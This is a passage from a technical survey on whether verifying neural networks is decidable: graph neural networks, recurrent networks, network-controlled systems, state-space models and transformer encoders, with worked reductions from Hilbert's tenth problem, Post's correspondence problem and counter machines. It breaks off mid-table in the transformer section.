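The remaining task is to turn a decomposed structure into a real graph. Suppose a global condition requires five times as many C-nodes as A-nodes. One A-node with five loops and five C-nodes meets all conditions under the looser rules, but no real graph with a single A-node does. We therefore take six copies, which gives six A-nodes with five loops each. For every pair of A-nodes, we remove one loop from each node and join the two by edges in both directions. Each A-node belongs to five pairs, so this uses up all its loops. The result is a real graph with 6 A-nodes, 30 edges between them and 30 C-nodes. The swaps do not change how many neighbours of each colour a node has, so the local conditions still hold.

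Copying isn't always possible, because the linear conditions may limit how many nodes a colour can have. For example, the looser rules allow a solution with exactly 3 A-nodes and 10 C-nodes, but a real graph with 3 A-nodes has at most 6 C-nodes. The proof therefore divides the structure into a kernel, which contains the nodes of such limited colours, and a village, which one can copy as often as necessary. The algorithm tries every kernel up to a size it computes in advance. For each kernel, it uses a system of linear conditions to check whether a matching village exists, and it answers no if no kernel has one.

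The theorem also covers some questions about whole graphs. If the last layer uses only global information, every node gets the same result, which then classifies the graph. Equivalence of two non-mixing networks is also decidable, because one can combine them into a network that accepts exactly where they disagree.

The paper gives no tight complexity bounds for the full logic. The problem is NEXP-hard for this logic because it is NEXP-complete for the outgoing-only fragment.

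### Mixing in outgoing-only networks

Mixing does not make satisfiability undecidable for outgoing-only networks with truncated ReLU activations. In the multiplication above, the network has to read incoming edges to check that exactly one y-node points to each x-node. Without this check, two y-nodes can point to the same three x-nodes, and the network would accept 2·3 = 3. The remaining condition is that each y-node has exactly z x-neighbours. If there is at least one y-node, a suitable graph exists whenever z ≤ x, which is a linear condition.

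The same simplification works in general. A node's history is the list of its vectors after each layer. A truncated ReLU network has finitely many possible histories on coloured graphs. For histories g and h, let n(g) be the number of nodes with history g, and let k(h, g) be the number of nodes with history g that a node with history h points to.

Two nodes with the same history may point to different numbers of nodes, but we can redirect one node's outgoing edges to the other's out-neighbours. Its history stays the same, and no other node changes, because no node's computation uses its incoming edges. So one number k(h, g) for each pair of histories is enough. Every layer's computation can then be written as linear conditions on the numbers n and k, even if the layer mixes. The only other requirement is that k(h, g) never exceed n(g), since a node can't point to more nodes than exist.

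An algorithm can guess which histories occur and check whether the resulting system has an integer solution. The number of histories is at most exponential in the size of the network, and each has a polynomial number of digits, so the problem is in NEXP.

The 2026 paper by Benedikt and colleagues states its outgoing-only results for the logic, not for networks. It proves that the outgoing-only version is NEXP-complete and adds that the logic remains decidable if its inequalities mix local and global counts. Their 2024 paper listed satisfiability as open for outgoing-only networks with global readout and truncated ReLU, or any other eventually constant activation (one that is constant below one threshold and above another). It also showed how to translate every such network into a formula of this logic, so the new result implies that satisfiability is decidable for these networks.

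It also settles universal satisfiability for these networks, which the 2024 paper had listed as open, because a formula with global counts can require the number of rejected nodes to be zero. One other case from that paper remains open: universal satisfiability for outgoing-only local networks with ordinary ReLU or another piecewise linear activation. The paper's list had no separate entry for non-mixing networks that read both directions, since it distinguished only local networks from those with global readout.

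### Passing on exact counts with ordinary ReLU

Ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, so a node can store its exact number of neighbours and pass it on. Suppose a node v points to two nodes p and q, where p points to some green nodes and q to some blue ones. A local ReLU network can check whether the two numbers are equal:

- In the first layer, each node counts the green and blue nodes it points to.
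- In the second layer, v adds up the counts of p and q and computes ReLU(green − blue) and ReLU(blue − green).
- In the third layer, v returns ReLU(1 − both results).

The output at v is 1 with 1,000 green and 1,000 blue nodes, but 0 if there is one more blue node. Benedikt and colleagues prove that no local network with truncated ReLU can make this distinction for all numbers of nodes. Once p and q have enough neighbours, adding more doesn't change their vectors, so v always receives the same values.

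This ability is enough to make satisfiability undecidable for local ReLU networks that read both edge directions, and Benedikt and colleagues again reduce from Hilbert's tenth problem. One way to encode x = y·z is to choose a root node r and let the three numbers be how many x-nodes, y-nodes and z-nodes it points to. A helper colour m represents the product. The network checks four conditions:

- Each y-node that r points to has no other incoming edges.
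- Each of these y-nodes points to as many m-nodes as r has z-nodes.
- No other node that r points to has an edge to an m-node.
- The number of two-step paths from r to m-nodes equals the number of x-nodes that r points to.

For 2·3 = 6, the root r points to two y-nodes, three z-nodes and six x-nodes, and each y-node points to three m-nodes. This gives six two-step paths from r to m-nodes, which equals the number of x-nodes. The y-nodes can share the same three m-nodes because the network counts paths.

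In the first layer, r counts its three z-nodes. In the second layer, each y-node receives this 3 through its incoming edge and compares it with its number of m-nodes. The network then passes any errors back to r, which also adds up the y-nodes' counts and compares the total with its number of x-nodes. With truncated ReLU, r could only output a value between 0 and 1, so the y-nodes could no longer check their numbers exactly.

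The root can check equations such as x = y + z from its own neighbour counts. Each product gets its own helper colour, and the network can check all equations at the same time. Six layers are enough for any number of equations, so limiting depth doesn't make the problem decidable. The problem does become decidable if degree is limited, because the tree argument for bounded degree then applies. The reduction needs unlimited degree because it represents each variable's value by the number of neighbours of one colour that the root has.

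Benedikt and colleagues also prove that satisfiability is undecidable for outgoing-only ReLU networks with global readout. The y-nodes no longer need an incoming edge, because a global sum gives every node the number of z-nodes in the graph. The network checks that each y-node points to this many m-nodes and that all other nodes point to none. A second global sum adds up the number of m-neighbours of each node to give y·z, which the network compares with the number of x-nodes.

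With ordinary ReLU, keeping local and global sums in separate layers does not make reachability decidable. A local layer can count a node's m-neighbours, and ReLU passes the exact count to the next layer, which compares it with a global sum. The decidability result for non-mixing networks therefore depends on truncated ReLU.

### Local ReLU networks that read only outgoing edges

Satisfiability is decidable for ReLU networks that are both local and outgoing-only. A classifier for scientific papers might have this form if it uses only the papers each paper cites. In the construction above, a y-node would no longer receive the number of z-nodes from r. The y-node could point back to a root node, but the network could not distinguish r from another root with a different number of z-nodes.

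In general, we can unfold the graph along its outgoing edges into a tree without changing the output at the chosen node. Each node's vector then depends only on the subtree below it. The subtrees below a node's children don't overlap, so we can choose each one independently.

There may be infinitely many possible values, but they follow a regular pattern. Suppose the first layer gives a node the value 3 if it is green, 5 if it is red, 8 if it is both and 0 if it is neither. The second layer then gives each node the sum of the values of the nodes it points to. The possible sums are the numbers 3a + 5b for natural numbers a and b, which include every natural number except 1, 2, 4 and 7. A network that accepts only if the sum is 7 is therefore unsatisfiable, which testing larger and larger graphs would never prove.

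Benedikt and colleagues use Presburger arithmetic formulas to describe such sets layer by layer. If a formula describes all possible histories of a child, another describes all sums of any number of such histories. Applying the weights and ReLUs gives a formula for the parent, because a ReLU only adds a case distinction between two linear formulas. After the last layer, an algorithm can check whether the resulting set contains an accepted value.

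This argument fails when a network also reads incoming edges, because all children receive input from the same parent and their values are no longer independent. In the multiplication above, every y-node compares its own count with the same unbounded number from r.

Benedikt and colleagues prove that satisfiability is NEXP-complete for local outgoing-only ReLU networks. With truncated ReLU, the same problem is PSPACE-complete.

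### Monotonic networks

Restricting the weights can also make satisfiability decidable for ordinary ReLU. A network is monotonic if adding nodes, edges or colours to its input never lowers an output. This holds, for example, if all weights are at least 0, even if some biases are negative. All the multiplication constructions use subtraction to reject nodes with too many neighbours. A monotonic network can't do this, because if it accepts a red node with three blue neighbours, it also accepts that node after we add a fourth blue neighbour.

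Sälzer points to a 2023 result by Tena Cucala and colleagues on monotonic max-sum networks, which can aggregate by sum or by maximum. With ReLU activations, 0/1 labels and a threshold on the output, every such network translates into a program in Datalog, a language of if-then rules. The rules may require two nodes to be different but never use "not". For example, a rule might accept v if v is red and has edges to two different blue nodes u and w. The conditions of such a rule describe a small graph that serves as a witness, so satisfiability is decidable.

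An algorithm can also check satisfiability directly for a sum network with non-negative weights. Among graphs with n nodes, the one in which every node has every colour and every possible edge, including loops, gives the largest outputs. As n grows, each entry of the vectors in this graph either becomes constant or increases without limit. The algorithm can determine which of these happens, layer by layer, and whether the output ever reaches the threshold.

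The following table lists the results for satisfiability on coloured graphs. "Both" in the third column includes undirected graphs.

| Activation | Sums | Edges read | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| truncated ReLU | local | outgoing or both | PSPACE-complete |
| truncated ReLU | local and global, in separate layers | both | decidable, no tight bound known |
| truncated ReLU | local and global, mixed | outgoing | decidable, in NEXP |
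| truncated ReLU | local and global, mixed | both | undecidable |
| ReLU | local | outgoing | NEXP-complete |
| ReLU | local | both | undecidable |
| ReLU | local and global | outgoing or both | undecidable |
| ReLU, monotonic network | local, sum or maximum | outgoing or both | decidable |

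## Classifying whole graphs whose nodes carry arbitrary numbers

A coloured graph needs many nodes to represent a large number, and all the undecidability proofs above rely on nodes with unlimited numbers of neighbours. If labels can be arbitrary numbers, a single node can store a number of any size, and reachability becomes undecidable for much simpler networks and graphs. Sälzer and Lange proved this at ICLR 2023, in the first impossibility result for GNN verification. According to their Theorem 1, no algorithm can decide for every graph classifier whether some graph makes it output exactly 0. The classifiers in the proof use ordinary ReLU and have a single layer of neighbour sums, followed by a sum over all nodes and an output network.

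The proof starts from an undecidable problem about words. It turns each instance of the problem into a system of linear conditions on a labelled graph, and then turns that system into a graph classifier.

### Post's correspondence problem

An instance of Post's correspondence problem is a finite list of tiles, each with an upper word and a lower word. The question is whether one or more tiles, with repeats allowed, can be placed in a row so that the upper words together spell the same as the lower words. Emil Post showed in 1946 that no algorithm decides this for every list of tiles. The problem is undecidable even when the words use only the letters a and b.

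Sälzer and Lange use an example with three tiles.

| Tile | Upper word | Lower word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution. The upper words are aab, ba, aab and b, and the lower words are aa, bb, aa and abb. Both rows spell aabbaaabb, although each tile after the first begins at a different position in the two rows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
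|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper letter | a | a | b | b | a | a | a | b | b |
| Tile that begins here (upper) | 1 | | | 3 | | 1 | | | 2 |
| Lower letter | a | a | b | b | a | a | a | b | b |
| Tile that begins here (lower) | 1 | | 3 | | 1 | | 2 | | |

One can find this solution by tracking the surplus, the letters by which one row is ahead of the other. Only tile 1 can come first, because the two words on every other tile differ within their first two letters. After tile 1, the upper row is ahead by b. Only tile 3 has a lower word that begins with b, and adding it leaves the upper row ahead by a. Another tile 1 leaves it ahead by ab, and tile 2 then makes the rows equal. In other instances the surplus can grow without limit. Some sets of tiles can simulate a computer program, with the surplus as its memory, so no algorithm can determine in general whether the rows will ever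 match.

### Linear conditions on a graph

Sälzer and Lange next introduce graph linear programming. A graph linear program has two parts:

- The node condition combines linear inequalities with "and" and "or". The inequalities may contain the entries of a node's own label and the sums of those entries over its neighbours. Every node must satisfy this condition.
- The graph condition is a list of linear inequalities on the totals of the label entries over all nodes.

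The problem is to decide whether some labelled graph satisfies both parts. For example, suppose every label is a single number. The node condition requires each node's label to be 1 and its neighbours' labels to add up to 1, and the graph condition requires all the labels to add up to 6. Three separate pairs of connected nodes, all labelled 1, satisfy this program. If the total must be 5, no graph without loops satisfies it, because every node would have exactly one neighbour, making the number of nodes even.

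Unlike ordinary linear programming, which has a fixed number of variables, a graph linear program does not specify how many nodes the graph has, so the number of unknown label entries is unlimited.

### Encoding a row of tiles as a graph

The reduction turns a list of tiles into a graph linear program that has a solution exactly when the tiles do. The graph contains three chains of nodes. The upper chain has one node for each letter of the upper row, followed by an end marker, and the lower chain has the same structure for the lower row. The third chain has one node for each tile in the sequence. Edges called rungs join each position of the upper chain to the same position of the lower chain. Each tile node has edges to the two positions where its upper and lower words begin.

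In the example, the upper and lower chains have ten nodes each and the tile chain has four, for a total of 24 nodes. The tile nodes have the following edges to the other two chains.

| Tile node | Tile | Upper position | Lower position |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| third | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| fourth | 2 | 9 | 7 |

This graph is easy to write down when a solution is known. Ensuring that no other kind of graph satisfies the program is harder, because a node has access only to its own label and the sum of its neighbours' labels. The conditions therefore have to enforce the structure of the chains as well as the spelling of the words.

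**Chains.** Entries with the value 0 or 1 act as colours that record which chain a node belongs to and whether it is a start, middle or end node. A start or end node must have one neighbour in its own chain, and a middle node must have two. Each node also stores its position number. The start has the number 1 and its neighbour in the chain has the number 2. Twice the number of each middle node must equal the sum of its two neighbours' numbers, so the third node has the number 3, the fourth has 4, and so on until the end of the chain.

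These local conditions do not exclude a separate ring of nodes. Three upper nodes can form a ring, three lower nodes can form another, and three rungs can connect the two. If all six nodes carry the number 5 and the letter a, every number is the average of its neighbours' numbers, and the local conditions hold at every node even though neither ring has a start. The graph condition excludes such rings by requiring each chain to have exactly one start and one end, and the number of nodes in the chain to equal the position number at its end. With the additional ring, the example would have 13 upper nodes, but the last position number would still be 10.

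Every upper node must have exactly one lower neighbour, which must have the same position number and letter, and every lower node must have exactly one such upper neighbour. The two chains therefore have the same length and spell the same word.

**Left and right.** A node receives one sum for all its neighbours, so the next letter must be made distinguishable from the previous one. The nodes of each chain carry the marks L, M, R, L, M, R and so on, so a node marked M, for example, has a left neighbour marked L and a right neighbour marked R. Labels have separate entries for the three marks, which keeps the two neighbours' contributions separate in the sum.

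**Complete tiles.** A node can use these entries to copy what its right neighbour stores about the letters ahead. In the example, tile words have at most three letters, so each node stores its own letter, the next two letters, and which of the next three positions begin a tile. The upper node at position 6, where tile 1 begins, can then check its whole word from its own label. The stored letters must be a, a and b, no tile may begin at position 7 or 8, and position 9 must be the start of another tile or the end marker.

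The two words must use the same tiles in the same order. Each tile node must have exactly one upper and one lower neighbour, and the same tile must begin at both. Each position where a tile begins must have exactly one tile node as its neighbour. Each tile node stores the position numbers of its upper and lower neighbours, and both numbers must increase along the tile chain. Edges therefore can't cross, so the nth tile node belongs to the nth tile in both words.

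If a graph satisfies all these conditions, its tile chain lists a solution to the instance of Post's problem, and any solution gives such a graph. Since no algorithm solves all instances of Post's problem, none solves all graph linear programs.

The description above corrects small errors in several formulas from the paper's appendix. For example, one formula requires the last node of a chain to have a smaller position number than its neighbour, when it should have a larger one. Another requires the end marker to have a letter, which the next part of the program forbids. Either error would leave the program without a solution, but neither affects the idea of the proof.

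### ReLU gadgets that detect violations

A graph classifier can check a graph linear program with small networks, called gadgets, that output 0 if a condition holds and a positive number otherwise. For "x is at most m", the gadget is

ReLU( ReLU(x − m) − ReLU(x − (m + 1)) )

The next table gives its values for m = 2.

| x | ReLU(x − 2) | ReLU(x − 3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
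| 5/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The output is positive exactly when x is greater than 2, and it never exceeds 1. This gadget is the truncated ReLU of x − m, built from ordinary ReLUs. In a graph linear program, x stands for any weighted sum of a node's own entries and its neighbours' sums.

One can check that x = m by adding the gadgets for "x is at most m" and "−x is at most −m". The printed formula has m instead of −m in the second gadget. With m = 2, it tests whether x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ 2, so it outputs 0 for every x from −2 to 2, whereas the correct version outputs 1 for x = 1. The mistake makes no difference when m = 0, the case the output network needs to check the total errors.

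Another gadget checks that a colour entry x is 0 or 1. It uses the distance |x − 1/2|, as in the 3SAT reduction for feed-forward networks. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(1/2 − |x − 1/2|) is 0 only at the two ends; at x = 1/4, for example, it is 1/4. The expression is also 0 outside this range, so the full gadget adds a check that x lies between 0 and 1.

To check that several conditions all hold, the network adds the outputs of their gadgets. This works only because no output is negative. Suppose every node should have the label 2, and a graph has two nodes labelled 1 and 3. If the network subtracted 2 from each label, the errors −1 and 1 would cancel and the global sum would be 0. The equality gadget instead outputs 1 at both nodes, so the total is 2. Any error makes the final sum positive, though the sum may not identify which nodes have errors.

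### Conditions joined by "or"

Many conditions apply only to certain nodes. For example, "a start node has the position number 1" means "the node is not a start node, or its position number is 1". Let f and g be the gadget outputs for the two parts, and let k be an upper bound on g. Sälzer and Lange combine them as

ReLU( g − k·ReLU(1 − f) )

If the first part holds, f = 0 and the result is ReLU(g − k) = 0. If the first part fails and f is at least 1, the result is g, so it depends only on the second part.

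This formula fails if f can lie strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if f = g = 1/2 and k = 1, both parts are violated, but the result is ReLU(1/2 − 1/2) = 0. Sälzer and Lange therefore restrict graph linear programs so that at least one part of every "or" contains only discrete entries, such as colours. When the entries are whole numbers, a violated inequality with integer coefficients is off by at least 1, so f can't be 1/2. Their reduction from Post's problem produces only programs of this kind.

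They add that general "or" conditions do not seem easy to express in a GNN, but taking the smaller of the two errors expresses them. Sälzer used this method in the 2026 proof of NEXP-hardness for graphs of bounded degree. With ordinary ReLUs, the smaller error is ReLU(f − ReLU(f − g)), which is 1/2 when f = g = 1/2 and 0 exactly when f or g is 0. The gadgets can therefore check any graph linear program, and only the formula that Sälzer and Lange chose needs discrete labels.

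### Assembling the classifier

The layer of neighbour sums computes all errors of the node condition at every node. It must also pass on the label entries that occur in the graph condition, which the published description omits. The classifier then sums these values over all nodes. Its output network checks that the total error is 0 and that the other totals satisfy the graph condition, then adds up the results of these checks.

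The earlier program requires each node to have the label 1, its neighbours' labels to add up to 1, and the total of all labels to be 6. On three separate pairs of nodes labelled 1, there are no errors, so the classifier outputs 0. On a path of three nodes labelled 1, the middle node's neighbour sum of 2 gives an error of 1, and the total of 3 instead of 6 gives another error of 1, so the classifier outputs 2.

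In general, the classifier outputs 0 on a graph if and only if the graph satisfies the program. An algorithm that decided whether a classifier can output 0 would therefore solve Post's correspondence problem.

The theorem also rules out complete verifiers for some robustness properties. Suppose a classifier with two classes should always score the first strictly higher than the second. We can use the output from the proof as the first score and always set the second score to 0. The first score is never negative, so the property fails only if some graph makes both scores 0, which happens exactly when the tiles have a solution. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every two-class graph classifier whether it always scores the first class higher.

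### Labels and degree

The main proof places no restrictions on the graphs, but Sälzer and Lange explain in their appendix that much smaller sets of graphs are enough. The labels need to contain only non-negative whole numbers. Most entries are colours, and only those that store position numbers have to be unbounded.

If the input specification permits only such labels, every violation contributes at least 1, since all conditions have integer coefficients, so the classifier outputs either 0 or at least 1. Replacing the output specification y = 0 with y ≤ 1/2 therefore makes no difference, and the problem remains undecidable even though the verifier does not have to distinguish 0 from a very small number. By contrast, the proof of NEXP-hardness for node classifiers relies on detecting arbitrarily small errors.

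The graph needs a maximum degree of only 4. An upper or lower node has at most two neighbours in its own chain, one across its rung and one in the tile chain. A tile node has at most two neighbours in its own chain and one in each of the other two. Reachability for graph classifiers with arbitrary labels therefore remains undecidable when the degree is limited to 4 or any larger number.

For node classifiers, a degree limit makes reachability decidable because it also limits the number of nodes that can affect the output. In a graph classifier, every node contributes to the global sum, so even with a degree limit, all the letters in a row can affect the output, however long the row is. Limiting the network's depth does not make the problem decidable either, since the undecidability proof uses only one layer of neighbour sums. A limit on the total number of nodes would restore decidability.

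### Why separate layers don't help

The theorem is compatible with the later result by Benedikt and colleagues that satisfiability is decidable for non-mixing networks. The classifier in Sälzer and Lange's proof also keeps its two kinds of sum apart, since it sums over neighbours in its only layer and over all nodes afterwards. But it uses arbitrary numbers and ordinary ReLU, whereas the decidability result requires coloured graphs and truncated ReLU. Benedikt and colleagues had already called Sälzer and Lange's theorems incomparable to their own in an earlier paper.

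The published construction needs unbounded labels to hold the position numbers. It needs ordinary ReLU only where the layer passes on the position number at the end of each chain, so that the output network can compare it with the number of nodes. All the error gadgets have versions with truncated ReLU, which can also pass on colours unchanged.

None of these papers settles whether reachability is decidable for graph classifiers with truncated ReLU and arbitrary labels. But Sälzer's encoding of Turing machines suggests a short proof that it is not. As before, three numbers between 0 and 1 store a complete configuration of a machine. The graph is now a single chain that contains one configuration per node, in the order in which the machine reaches them. The marks L, M and R again separate left from right neighbours. The network checks the following conditions:

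- A start node stores the machine's initial configuration and has no left neighbour.
- An end node stores an accepting configuration and has no right neighbour.
- Every node except a start node has exactly one left neighbour.
- Every node except an end node has exactly one right neighbour, which stores a possible next configuration.
- The graph has at least one start node.

Only the last condition concerns the whole graph. The others are finite lists of linear conditions joined by "or", and Sälzer shows that truncated ReLUs can compute an error between 0 and 1 for any such list. The global sum adds up these errors and counts the start nodes.

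Suppose the machine accepts after a single step, such as the move from state p to state q in the earlier tape example. Then a graph with two connected nodes that store the configurations before and after this step passes every check.

Conversely, suppose a graph passes every check. A walk that begins at a start node and keeps moving to the right neighbour can't return to an earlier node, because the start node has no left neighbour and every other node has only one. The graph is finite, so the walk reaches an end node, and the configurations along it form an accepting run. The graph may also contain separate rings, but they don't affect this run. No algorithm can therefore decide whether such a classifier can output 0, since it would also decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine accepts its input.

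If this argument is correct, arbitrary labels make reachability undecidable even with truncated ReLU, separate layers and at most two neighbours per node. The argument is only a sketch based on Sälzer's encoding, not a published theorem, so it needs independent checking.

With ordinary ReLU, the problem can be undecidable even without arbitrary labels, but only if the degree is unlimited. Satisfiability is undecidable for local ReLU networks on coloured graphs of unlimited degree, and this carries over to graph classifiers because they can detect whether any node is accepted by adding up the outputs of all nodes. If the degree is limited, each layer can produce only finitely many vectors on coloured graphs, and an algorithm can list them. A formula with local Presburger quantifiers can then describe which nodes end up with each vector. The total over the graph depends only on how many nodes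 have each vector, so a condition on the classifier's output becomes a combination of linear inequalities in these counts. This is a formula without mixing, and the 2026 algorithm by Benedikt and colleagues decides whether some graph satisfies it.

For graphs of degree at most 4, reachability for ReLU graph classifiers is therefore decidable if the labels come from a fixed finite set, and undecidable if they can contain arbitrary whole numbers.

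## Sequences of any length

Text, sensor readings and event logs are sequences that can be arbitrarily long, just as graphs can be arbitrarily large. For a network that reads sequences of symbols from a finite alphabet, satisfiability is the question of whether it accepts at least one sequence. This is decidable if the length is limited, because there are only finitely many sequences to try. Without a limit, decidability depends on how the network carries information along the sequence and how precisely it stores numbers.

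### A recurrent network that runs a program

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, its state. For each item, it computes the next state by applying the same feed-forward network to the current state and the item. A longer sequence therefore takes more steps, whereas a GNN has the same number of layers for every graph.

This is enough to simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, and its memory is two counters, c and d, that hold natural numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (leaving 0 unchanged), jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it ever stops.

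The network's state consists of three numbers: the current line p and the counters c and d. For each line ℓ, the network computes a flag

ReLU( ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) )

which is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number p. It tests whether c is zero with ReLU(1 − c), which is 1 if c = 0 and 0 if c is at least 1. The following program uses all four kinds of instruction:

```
0: add 1 to c
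1: subtract 1 from c
2: if c = 0, jump to line 4
3: add 1 to d
4: stop
```

Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the flags for lines 0 to 3, and let z = ReLU(1 − c). The number j = ReLU(a₂ + z − 1) is 1 exactly when the program is at line 2 and c is 0. The next state is then

p′ = p + a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + j

c′ = ReLU(c + a₀ − a₁)

d′ = d + a₃

The flags move the program to the next line, and j moves it one line further, so it goes from line 2 to line 4. The next table shows the program's three steps.

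| Step | State (p, c, d) | Flag equal to 1 | z | j | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | a₀ | 1 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | a₁ | 0 | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0) | a₂ | 1 | 1 | (4, 0, 0) |

At line 4 all flags are 0, so the state no longer changes. If line 2 jumped to line 0 instead, the term j in the first formula would become −3j, the third step would lead back to (0, 0, 0), and the program would never stop. That loop is easy to spot, but other programs run forever without repeating a state because their counters grow.

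Suppose a recurrent network performs these updates whatever symbols it reads, and accepts if p is the line with the stop instruction. If the program stops, the network accepts every sequence that is long enough, and otherwise it accepts none. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable for recurrent ReLU networks, even with a one-symbol alphabet and a state of three numbers.

Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, trace this kind of result to Siegelmann and Sontag, who in 1991 proved undecidability for networks with truncated ReLU. In 1996, Hyötyniemi encoded two-counter machines in recurrent networks with ordinary ReLU. With truncated ReLU, every state value lies between 0 and 1, so the network has to store unlimited data in the digits of fractions, as in Sälzer's encoding of tapes.

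### Networks that control a system

Schilling and Zimmermann study a feed-forward network that controls a system, called the plant, such as a car. In each step, the network reads the plant's state x and returns a control signal u = N(x). The plant then moves to a new state P(x, u). The reachability question is whether the plant can get from some permitted initial state to a target state, such as a collision, in any number of steps.

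The problem was already known to be undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants, even without a network. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that it is also undecidable for the trivial plant P(x, u) = u, which takes the network's output as its new state. The loop through the plant makes the feed-forward network recurrent, so it can run a counter program.

Their network contains one gadget per instruction, and the gadgets run in parallel. Each gadget changes the state only if the program is at its line, and otherwise returns it unchanged. For the program above, the four gadgets return one new state and three copies of the old one. The output layer adds these together and subtracts the old state three times, which leaves the new state. Such a network needs only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights. The problem is undecidable even with a single initial state and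 a target consisting of one equation.

A network with one hidden layer is also enough if the number of inputs can grow with the program. The construction places the six hidden layers side by side in a single layer and passes the intermediate results around the loop, so seven steps of the new network compute one step of the original. A 1 that circulates through seven additional entries marks when a result is complete.

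If there is one initial state, a verifier can run the system step by step and will eventually find the target if it is reachable. With infinitely many initial states, it has to track the set of possible states at each step. For example, if the initial state is any number from 1 to 2 and each step doubles it, the possible states are 2 to 4 after one step and 64 to 128 after six, so the verifier finds that 100 is reachable. If the target is −1, the search never ends, because every possible state is positive.

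Schilling and Zimmermann show that a verifier can compute these sets, making reachability semi-decidable, if a finite automaton can recognise the plant's behaviour by reading the binary digits of its inputs and outputs in parallel. This class includes plants that switch between several linear rules, which can model adaptive cruise control. It also includes the trivial plant, so no complete verifier exists for the class.

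### State-space models

State-space models also read a sequence step by step, but their recurrence is simpler. Each layer computes

hₜ = G(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

where xₜ is the input at step t, G(xₜ) is a matrix called the gate, and B(xₜ) is a vector. A ReLU network then computes the layer's output from hₜ and xₜ. The ReLUs don't affect the next state of the same layer, so the counter simulation above does not work directly.

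Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, put the machine's run into the input instead. Each symbol names an action and the line that the machine reaches next. For the program above, the word is "add, line 1", "subtract, line 2", "zero test, line 4". The model only has to check that the run is correct, which takes three layers:

- The first layer adds up the changes to each counter, which for c gives 1, 0 and 0.
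- The second layer recovers the previous line and checks each action. A subtraction must not leave a counter below 0, and a zero test must find a 0.
- The third layer adds up all errors.

The model accepts a word if the total error is 0 and the last line is the final one. It accepts some word if and only if the machine halts, so satisfiability is undecidable.

The second layer keeps track of the previous symbol by storing the history of each bit x as hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ. Subtracting the current bit leaves hₜ₋₁/4, which is at least 1/4 if the previous bit was 1 and less than 1/12 if it was 0. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the values of h are 1, 1/4 and 17/16. At the third step, 17/16 − 1 = 1/16 < 1/12, so the previous bit was 0.

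Rounding makes satisfiability decidable if the number of bits is fixed. With b bits per number, d numbers per layer and L layers, the states of all layers together can take at most 2^(Ldb) combinations of values. In a longer word, some combination occurs twice, and cutting out the part between the two occurrences doesn't change the result. With one layer and three numbers of 8 bits, every satisfiable model therefore accepts some word of at most about 17 million symbols. An algorithm can guess such a word symbol by symbol and store only the current values, which puts the problem in PSPACE. The argument also works for recurrent networks.

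Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for diagonal models, in which the gate is a diagonal matrix that may depend on the input. Six bits are enough for hardness. The proof reduces from linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events in a sequence. A typical statement is "b has occurred, and a has held ever since". It is true now if b is true now, or if a is true now and the statement was true one step earlier. The recurrence hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + bₜ expresses this, and its gate aₜ depends on the input. (When a and b both hold for many steps, h grows beyond 1, so the published version needs arithmetic that stops at its largest value instead of wrapping round. A gate that is 0 whenever b holds would avoid this.)

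Time-invariant models use the same gate at every step, so they cannot use this recurrence. If the number of bits is part of the instance and written in unary, their reachability problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE, but its exact complexity is unknown.

### How a transformer finds its place

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, process all positions of a sequence in parallel. An encoder takes a complete word as input and returns a single output. A function called the embedding first maps each symbol and its position to a vector. In each layer, the encoder computes scores for all positions relative to each position, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. A feed-forward network then combines this average with the position's own vector. The encoder's output depends on the final vector at the last position.

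Some transformer decoders write intermediate symbols and read them back. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that these decoders can simulate any Turing machine if the number of intermediate steps is unlimited. It follows directly that verifying them is undecidable. For encoders, which have a fixed number of layers, undecidability needs a separate proof.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove undecidability for encoders with the following components:

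- The embedding contains the position number p, the sum 0 + 1 + … + p, a mark for the first position and a number for the symbol.
- The score is a small ReLU network applied to a scalar product of linear functions of the two vectors.
- The weights come from hardmax, which gives equal weight to all positions with the highest score and 0 to the rest.
- ReLU networks compute all other steps.

The reduction starts from a tiling problem, which specifies a finite set of square tiles and which tiles may lie next to or below each other. The task is to fill a triangle whose rows contain 1, 2, 3 and so on tiles, with a given tile at the start and another at the end of the last row. The triangle may have any number of rows. No algorithm solves all such problems, because the rows can represent a Turing machine's tape after each step. A machine that starts at the left end of its tape can change at most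 one more cell with every step, so the triangle has enough room for the tape's contents.

A word lists the tiles row by row, and the transformer has to compute where each tile belongs. The next table shows how it does this for a triangle with three rows.

| Position p | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum 0 + … + p | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Positions with a sum of at most p | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
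| Average of the first-position mark | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Column | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
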